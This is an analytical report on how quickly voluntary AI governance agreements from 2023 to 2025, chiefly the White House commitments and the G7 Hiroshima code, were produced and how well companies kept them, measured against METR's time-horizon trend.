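# Speed and Durability of Fast-Made AI Governance Agreements, 2023 to 2025

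## What non-binding AI agreements are, and how their speed and durability can be measured

A non-binding AI agreement is a public promise, code of conduct or official report on artificial intelligence that governments or companies adopt without passing a law or ratifying a treaty. No court or regulator can use the agreement itself to punish anyone who ignores it. Between 2023 and 2025, governments obtained several such texts within months of asking for them. Texts obtained this quickly can be called "fast-track instruments".

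Three non-binding agreements and one scientific review matter most. In July 2023, seven American companies agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments about safety testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the Hiroshima Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold. The scientific review is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments requested it at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it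 has no signatories.

### Why governments turned to voluntary texts in 2023

Four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government asked its regulators to focus on high risks from AI rather than hypothetical ones, to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens, and to regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe ChatGPT as the event that made people doubt whether this light-touch approach would be enough. In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and they judge that people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer.

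No G7 country had a general AI statute in force in 2023, and the EU was still negotiating its own. Existing laws were narrow. California's Bot Disclosure Act, for example, requires automated agents to identify themselves when they deal with people online. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit but, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, held back from regulating the development of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

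A government deciding how to regulate AI can start on a bill and wait, or it can ask for voluntary commitments now. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Voluntary agreements make this dilemma easier to manage because the parties can revise them without a vote in any parliament. The preference for such agreements long predates AI. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) observed that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements to precise, legally binding ones.

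Summits then supplied the deadlines. They were held at Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and a host government wants something to announce on the day. A fixed date matters more than it may seem. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended a voluntary code for technology companies and a global AI summit in London. It wanted the summit held by the end of 2019, but it took place four years late.

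### Three scales of bindingness

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three scales instead of classing them, as people usually do, as either binding or not. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that their conduct is subject to legal procedures and remedies. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a third party to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Bindingness is how far an agreement constrains its signatories, the companies or states that have publicly agreed to it, when all three scales are considered together.

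An agreement can rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise, but its parties expressly denied it legal force. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a binding treaty, but most of its commitments only urge action in general terms.

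An AI company might make a pledge like this invented one: "Before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company will give an outside laboratory 30 days of access, and will publish the laboratory's findings within two weeks of release. This statement creates no legal obligations." Its precision is high, because anyone with the training records and the relevant dates could check whether the company had kept it. Its obligation is as low as possible, since Abbott and colleagues rank an explicit denial of legal intent below even a recommendation. Delegation is also low, because the company picks the laboratory and nobody can rule on a breach. If the laboratory published the findings itself, delegation would rise a step, to something like independent monitoring and publicity, but obligation would not change. By contrast, a statute consisting only of the line "developers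 shall take appropriate care" would have full obligation but hardly any precision, so much would depend on the courts.

How binding an agreement is and how well parties comply with it are separate questions. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legal force improves it, which is what we want to find out about AI pledges. A precise rule does not always constrain more than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55. Vague wording is a problem because, when no court or agency stands behind a text, the people it is meant to govern interpret it for themselves, as is normal with voluntary AI commitments. The paper's table of examples puts the Group of 7 (G7) itself in the bottom row, low on all three scales, alongside spheres of influence and the balance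 of power, though a G7 text can be more precise than the body that issued it.

### Fast, lasting, and what can become of a promise

Production time is the number of days between the public mandate or first meeting for an instrument and the publication of its text. The start date is imprecise because officials may talk to companies for weeks before anyone announces anything. Durability is whether an instrument's promises are still in force, and whether signatories still act on them, after the first deadline, a change of government or a change in commercial pressure. If a promise has not yet faced any of these, its durability is untested. For the International AI Safety Report, which contains no promises, durability can only mean that new editions keep appearing and governments keep backing them.

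A promise can come to one of five ends:

- Its signatory implemented it: the company did what it said, on time, and outsiders can check.
- The signatory implemented it in part, or late, or for some models only.
- The signatory never implemented it, and the deadline went by without visible action.
- The signatory weakened it or withdrew it, by rewriting the text to demand less or by dropping it.
- A legislature or regulator absorbed it into law, so that a voluntary promise became a duty.

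These outcomes can follow one another. A company may publish a safety framework on time and weaken it a year later, so a fair count has to record the latest outcome and keep the earlier one with its date. A company may also have carried out a promise recorded as "never implemented" without disclosing it. Absorption into law does not prove that a promise worked, since a legislature can enact one that half the signatories had ignored.

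Absorption into more precise or binding rules does happen, sometimes quickly. The parties to the vague Vienna Convention of 1985 added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later, and the aspirational Universal Declaration of Human Rights eventually led to a binding covenant. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most AI risk management remained voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

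An agreement's measured success depends on what is counted. Suppose that ten companies sign a text with eight clauses. One company keeps all eight, and each of the other nine keeps six. Counting agreements gives one text, partly implemented. Counting the companies that kept every clause gives a success rate of 10%. Counting every clause for every company gives 62 promises kept out of 80, or 78%. The number of clauses that all ten companies kept could be six, if the nine all skipped the same two, or zero, if they skipped different ones. All these figures are accurate, so a government can defend the agreement with the 78% figure while a critic cites the 10%.

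Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The count includes both signatories and near-signatories, and it doesn't measure how many of its framework's clauses each company then followed. It also combines companies that wrote their first framework with companies that revised an old one, possibly weakening it.

### A yardstick for speed when the technology moves

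A hundred days is a short time to write a law, but AI may change a lot in that time. One way to compare the pace of rule-making with the pace of AI progress is to use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

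Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure in three steps. They collected 170 tasks in software and research, ranging from one second to 30 hours of work, and for most of them timed skilled professionals. They ran each model about eight times on each task. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

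where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and β the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer; σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, gave a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

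Progress seems to have sped up since. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019, in its January 2026 table, which uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Some of the change comes from the choice of tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set.

The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of the 2025 paper's main authors estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post that reworks METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a systematic error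 in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned on its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that such charts greatly overstate the length of real research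 tasks an AI can finish. He may well be right, which would mean that the charts measure the pace of progress on tidy software tasks rather than the pace of AI in general.

The EU AI Act, the most prominent binding law of the period, illustrates how the measure works. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, both bodies approved the text in the spring of 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after it was proposed. At one doubling every 207 days, that is 5.8 doublings, with a range of 5.0 to 7.2 across the confidence interval. The time horizon of the best models on METR's tasks would have grown about 55-fold over that period.

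Dividing by a constant converts days into another unit and adds no evidence about the law. The ratio does not show that AI became 55 times more dangerous or more useful. According to the METR note, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, and horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Nor does the ratio show that the final Act was 5.8 doublings out of date, because lawmakers kept rewriting the 2021 proposal and added rules for general-purpose models, which it had lacked.

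The start and end dates are also debatable. The Act took more than 1,600 days if the count starts with the Commission's white paper of February 2020, which is closer to a public mandate. The count from the proposal falls to 1,178 days if it ends when the EU published the text, on 12 July 2024. Any comparison with a voluntary text has to use the same kind of start and end for both.

The same delay spans more doublings when models improve faster. At the 89-day rate, another law that took 1,198 days would span more than 13 doublings, and even a text that took 100 days would span one. Faster doubling also makes durability harder to achieve, because a promise has to hold for models that its drafters never saw. In METR's January 2026 table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and companies that signed commitments in the summer of 2023 were making promises about something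 like that model. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, has a time horizon of 320 minutes.

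## The White House commitments, from drafting in 2023 to the first full scoring

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and stressed their responsibility for the safety of what they were building. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The production time was 78 days, counting from 4 May, the date usually given for the meeting. A later White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), gives only the month, and any day in May would put the production time between 51 and 81 days. Seventy-eight days is about 0.4 of a time-horizon doubling, compared with 5.8 for the EU AI Act.

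After the May meeting, the White House held another on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. The administration also consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments. Only the administration and seven companies had to accept the wording, which probably explains much of the speed.

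The published text names no drafters and doesn't show which side proposed which words. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) described the Biden administration as the broker. The text has no deadlines, numerical thresholds, named auditor, penalties or withdrawal procedure. The companies promised to test their models, but they did not promise to hold back a model that failed. They made no pause pledge, which is a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below a stated threshold.

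The administration acknowledged the lack of enforcement, calling the commitments "only a first step" and writing that AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calling the pledges valuable but saying they had to lead to binding regulation.

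On 12 September 2023, 53 days after the first announcement, eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the companies' promises under safety, security and trust.

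The first commitment is to red-team models, which means attacking or misusing them to find out what can go wrong. The companies agreed to use outside experts as well as their own staff, and to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. In the second commitment, they agreed to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for this.

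The third commitment concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, give access only to staff whose jobs require it, and set up a programme for detecting insider threats. The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to existing bug bounty programmes.

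The fifth commitment is to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether an item came from the company's systems. The sixth is to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, effects on societal risks and results in adversarial tests. The seventh is to prioritize research on societal risks. The eighth is to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, to support the training of students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

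These commitments differ greatly in precision. A watermark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt. An engineer could build a system to that description. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to say what conduct, short of open neglect, would break that promise.

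The White House's publicity also described the commitments more broadly than the text did. The September fact sheet said that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". In July, the companies had signed a promise to red-team major public releases of new models "within scope", which covered much less than all their AI systems.

### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

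In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover the models people were already using. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's reading of the text, describes the pledges as applying only to the next generation of models.

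The durability of the commitments depends partly on what "current" means. Suppose that in 2025 a signatory releases a model that is more powerful than GPT-4 but less powerful than a rival's best model. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover the model. If "current" moves with the industry, they don't, and they would never cover new models from a company that always came second. The named examples favour the July 2023 reading, under which the commitments cover more models every year. Even under that reading, nobody defined "overall more powerful" by a benchmark or an amount of computing.

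For the September signatories, the White House changed the standard for coverage to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", probably because a company such as Cohere or Adobe could have signed the July version without ever building a model that it covered. The new wording made the commitments applicable to each of the eight companies, but it let them release any number of weaker models without having to test or report on them.

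The text has no expiry date. The companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is weaker than undertaking to keep them until then. The clause also does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether the issues are substantially the same, so a company could argue that European rules had ended its commitments to the White House. If no such regulations came into force, the commitments would continue.

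The White House commitments formally survived the change of government. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments, which were easy to leave in place because they had no legal force to repeal.

Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement but saw one possible legal consequence. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and it has previously treated broken public promises as deceptive. Obligation is therefore low but perhaps not zero. The commission would still need a promise specific enough to show that a company had broken it, so the phrase "commit generally" gives a company some protection. On delegation, the Associated Press noted that some commitments call for third-party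 oversight but do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Two checks after one year

The commitments had no official monitor, so journalists made the first checks. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. It notes that she relied on the companies' own brief answers.

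Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from about the same time, drew on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had been assessing AI companies for a project called AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He thought the commitment was worded so loosely that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models arguably complied.

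He also thought some companies had broken their commitments. According to the article, OpenAI's bounty programme excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

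Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o, its new model that spring, into one week. According to a whistleblower, staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The first commitment doesn't specify how long or how thoroughly a company should test, so a rushed week of red-teaming may well satisfy it.

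### Thirty indicators, sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to score every signatory on every commitment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into an indicator that a company either meets or doesn't, which gave 480 scores across the 16 companies. They counted only information that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

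The researchers first assembled each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards and safety policies. Then, for each pair of company and indicator, they used a script to query the AI search engine Perplexity about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023, and read the pages it returned. They pooled the sources from both searches. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Where they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

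The insider threat clause shows how a promise was scored. In the third commitment, the companies promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", with protections like those for their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran an insider threat detection programme for its models or AI services. The scorers did not judge whether the programme was robust or whether it matched the protection of trade secrets.

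Two of the sixteen companies got the point. Anthropic earned it because its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Palantir got it by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Meta got zero because it had stated an intention but there was no evidence that it had acted on it. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but got zero because it gave no clear sign of using it on its own AI systems. For OpenAI, the researchers recorded "No evidence found" and cited a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which they could not count because their rules excluded press reports.

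The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. When scores are yes or no and about half are yes, two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so these scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They disagreed on 117 pairs, an average of about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two indicators between two companies means little. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, which makes the agreement rate a rough measure of how imprecise the text is.

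### What the scoring found

OpenAI came first with 25 indicators out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13.3%. The median score was 50.0%.

The sixteen companies earned 256 of 480 possible points, or 53.3%, and none met all 30 indicators. Every company reported its models' capabilities and joined a forum on safety standards, but no other indicator was met by all sixteen. These two results are weak evidence of effort, because companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and each got the forum point for belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up.

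The averages for the eight commitments range from 23% to 92%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Indicator that the fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Covering all the listed risk areas (2 of 16) |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Sharing with government (2) |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% | Insider threat detection (2) |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% | Establishing bounties, contests or prizes (4) |
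| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Safety evaluations; adversarial test results (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

Watermarking scored highest by a wide margin, but the researchers gave half of the companies all four points because the commitment did not apply to them. The flagship products examined from Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI did not generate audio or images. The other eight companies averaged about 84%, still a comparatively high score, even though Apple received zero.

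Default points distort the overall ranking. Cohere has 13 points out of 30, or 43%, but four of them are for watermarks it had no reason to make. On the other 26 indicators, it scores 35%. Removing the default points, 32 for watermarking across the eight companies and three for Palantir on weight security, leaves 221 points out of 445 and lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members are the July signatories minus Inflection. Inflection, which never joined the forum, scored 36.7%, about the same as the weaker September companies. One company is weak evidence,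 but its score suggests that early signing mattered less than being a large developer with staff to write policies and reports.

Membership itself also earned points, because the researchers accepted it as proof that a company shared information with other companies and that its forum circulated information on risks. Removing those two indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so the members' lead doesn't depend on them.

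### Numbers that disagree

Wang and colleagues give different figures for some of their main results. They put the average score at 53% in the abstract of the paper's full version, 54% in the abstract of the conference version, and 53.3% in the body of both. The individual company scores listed in the text average 52.5%. For model-weight security, they put the average at 17% in both abstracts and 22.9% in the body.

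Palantir's score accounts for most of the difference between 52.5% and 53.3%, and a single disputed point for Scale AI, on sharing information with other companies, accounts for the rest. The detailed appendix gives Palantir all three weight-security points by default, which makes the average for that commitment 22.9%. Without those points the average is 16.7%, which the abstracts round to 17%. The researchers also list Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security and write that no company received full marks. Both statements are true only if Palantir did not get the default points. The researchers seem to have changed their minds about Palantir and updated only some of the figures.

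None of this changes the order of the leading companies, and a change of a point or two in the average hardly matters. The weight-security figure matters more because the researchers present it as a main finding, and it changes by more than a third depending on how they treat a company that may have no frontier model to protect.

### Weaknesses of the scoring

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and they acknowledge that the companies had not agreed to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company might also have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. The low score for weight security is therefore poor evidence that security was bad, and better evidence that nobody outside the companies could check it.

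A lack of published evidence matters more for the public reporting commitment, because the companies had promised to publish. All sixteen described their models' capabilities and fifteen described inappropriate uses, but only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations, and only five for publishing the results of adversarial tests. The low score on safety evaluations is partly due to a strict criterion. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some evaluations, but lost the point because these did not cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The text of the commitment does mention dangerous capabilities, though it lets companies withhold what would be irresponsible to disclose. On a looser reading, at least nine companies would have earned the point. The low score on adversarial test results is harder to explain away.

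Apple placed last partly because it signed in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off, while every other signatory had more than fifteen months. Timing can't explain the gap between the July and September 2023 signatories in the same way, because the two groups signed less than two months apart.

More seriously, the researchers had no baseline. They did not score the companies' conduct before they signed, or score any companies that never signed, so the results don't show which conduct began after the pledge. Some of the credited conduct is older. Salesforce has a point for protecting children because of a task force announced in 2019, and Meta's points for climate research and AI education rest on posts from 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, made agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access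 to their models. Those agreements came after the pledge, but the institute's invitation may have influenced the companies more than the pledge did.

The researchers also scored one flagship model per company without establishing that it was powerful enough to fall within the commitments. They chose Phi-4 for Microsoft and Gemini 1.0 for Google, though Google had released Gemini 1.5 well before the cut-off. For Google's intended uses, they cited a model card for Gemma, a separate family of models. Some of the zeros may therefore be for models the commitments did not cover, and points may have been awarded for information about a different model.

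There is a sharper conflict with the 2024 checks. Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues give OpenAI both bounty points because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". Their source, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the programme, is older than Transformer's article, so a later policy change is unlikely to explain the conflict, and one of the two accounts is probably wrong. Without those two points, OpenAI would fall to 76.7%, level with Google and behind Anthropic.

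The two accounts agree on self-replication. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that Microsoft or Meta red-teamed for it, so they gave neither company the point for covering all the listed risks. They say their findings also largely match those of MIT Technology Review, but that match is less clear. Heikkilä found more evidence of red-teaming than of public reporting, whereas Wang and colleagues' scores for the same seven companies average 57% on red-teaming and 75% on public reporting. The difference may arise because Heikkilä asked companies what they had done, while Wang and colleagues read what they had published.

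A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure quality. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its documentation for a later model, o1, and the hurried week that the Washington Post described would not have lowered them. Meta received its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them. The scoring therefore gives companies that publish something favourable an advantage over those that disclose little.

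### Precise, targeted and verifiable

Wang and colleagues offer three recommendations for future commitments. The first is to make them precise by stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They suggest putting these details in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Agreeing on such details would probably have slowed the White House down. Four academics with no commercial interest in the answers had to discuss a quarter of their scores, and seven companies negotiating the same criteria with officials would have had far more to argue about.

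Their second recommendation is to target commitments at particular companies or at one layer of the industry. The White House asked essentially the same things of OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and Palantir, which, as far as the researchers knew, does not. It did tailor a separate set of commitments against image-based sexual abuse in 2024, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties to match their different platforms.

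The third is to make commitments publicly verifiable, for example by having each company report, six months after signing, what it has done about each promise. Eight signatories had published accounts of their own conduct by the time of the study, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept the information-sharing commitment by releasing public material, but the researchers credited this only as public reporting. They praised Anthropic for a page that lists all its voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions, but did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

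Of these changes, the six-month report would have taken the least time to add in 2023. It needed one more sentence and a date, and it would have given the commitments the deadline they lacked. The first seven signatories' reports would have been due in January 2024.

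## The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, from a text in 2023 to a reporting system in 2025

The White House never set a deadline for its signatories to report on their promises. The G7 built a reporting system for its own voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct, but did not open it until 466 days after publishing the code.

### A text in 163 days

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan on 20 May 2023, about two weeks after the chief executives' meeting at the White House. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October, 163 days after the launch. This was about twice as long as the White House commitments took, and equal to 0.8 of a time-horizon doubling at the 207-day rate.

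The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, did the preparatory work by surveying the G7 governments about generative AI. In September, the G7's digital ministers issued a statement on the next steps, and officials then consulted people outside government. The G7 seems to have agreed on the guiding principles, a shorter text on which the code is based, before the code itself, because the principles include a promise to write one.

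The officials had a template, and the Bletchley summit gave them a deadline. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that the G7 announced the code on the day President Biden issued his executive order on AI. The summit opened two days later, and a code published after it would have looked late.

The G7 modelled its code on the White House text of July. Eight of the code's 11 actions match the eight White House commitments, and some of the wording is the same. Like the White House, the G7 wants a "robust insider threat detection program", suggests contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, and says that watermarks need not contain information about the user. The borrowing is unsurprising, since the United States belongs to the G7, and it probably saved weeks.

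Some sources give a later date because they describe a larger package. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, that ministers adopted the Hiroshima "Comprehensive Policy Framework" in December 2023. This package consists of the OECD's survey report, the guiding principles, the code and some joint projects. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* dates the code to 30 October and the ministers' statement to 1 December. Counting to 1 December would give 195 days, but companies could read and use the code from October.

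### The eleven actions

| Action in the Hiroshima code | Closest White House commitment |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Red-teaming |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Third-party reporting |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and proper uses | Public reporting |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing |
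| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | No separate commitment |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards | Model-weight security |
| 7. Develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Watermarking and provenance |
| 8. Prioritize research on societal, safety and security risks | Research on societal risks |
| 9. Build AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Society's greatest challenges |
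| 10. Help develop international technical standards | No separate commitment |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | No separate commitment |

The G7 addressed the code to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems" and named no model or threshold. This avoids the White House text's ambiguity about which frontier counts as current, but only by letting each organisation decide whether its own systems are advanced enough to be covered.

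The risks listed under action 1 go beyond those in the White House text. They include nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Under action 3, the G7 asks for a transparency report on every significant new release, with details of safety evaluations and red-teaming results. Few of the White House signatories had earned points from Wang and colleagues for either.

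### Advice without signatures

Most sentences in the code use "should" or "are encouraged to", and many add "as appropriate" or "where feasible". The wording is weakest in action 11, where the G7 encourages organisations to take "appropriate measures" on training data and put in place "appropriate safeguards" for copyright. The code's last line reads that organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks", which is milder wording than the law itself would use.

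Under one firmer sentence in the code, organisations "should not" develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Read literally, this goes further than the White House commitments, in which no company promised to hold back a dangerous model. But a pause pledge needs a stated threshold, and the G7 doesn't define "substantial" or say who would judge it, so a company could endorse the sentence without making such a pledge.

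The G7 governments agreed on the code among themselves and then called on organisations to follow it. Organisations did not sign it, although in a few places it states that they "commit to" something. The G7 mentions that organisations "may endorse" the code, but the text has no list of signatories and no procedure for joining.

"Compliance" therefore means less here than it did for the White House commitments. A company that ignores all 11 Hiroshima actions has only declined advice, whereas one that signed the White House commitments and then tested nothing would have broken a promise. The possible American remedy for broken public promises, already weak for the White House text, would not apply here until a company made a public statement about its own conduct.

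In the code's clearest promise, the governments themselves "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. In terms of bindingness, the code had low obligation, uneven precision and, at that point, no delegation.

### Monitoring took nearly three times as long

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, 137 days after the code, ministers committed to a monitoring mechanism, and the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to develop one. G7 leaders backed the plan in their Apulia communiqué.

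The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) describes how the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, then tested it on 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The organisations ranged from developers of advanced AI to start-ups and auditing firms. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency at the time. The OECD presented the results to the members on 18 September. The plan for the rest of the year was to shorten the questionnaire, compare it with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to duplicate work, build an online form and design a brand for participants.

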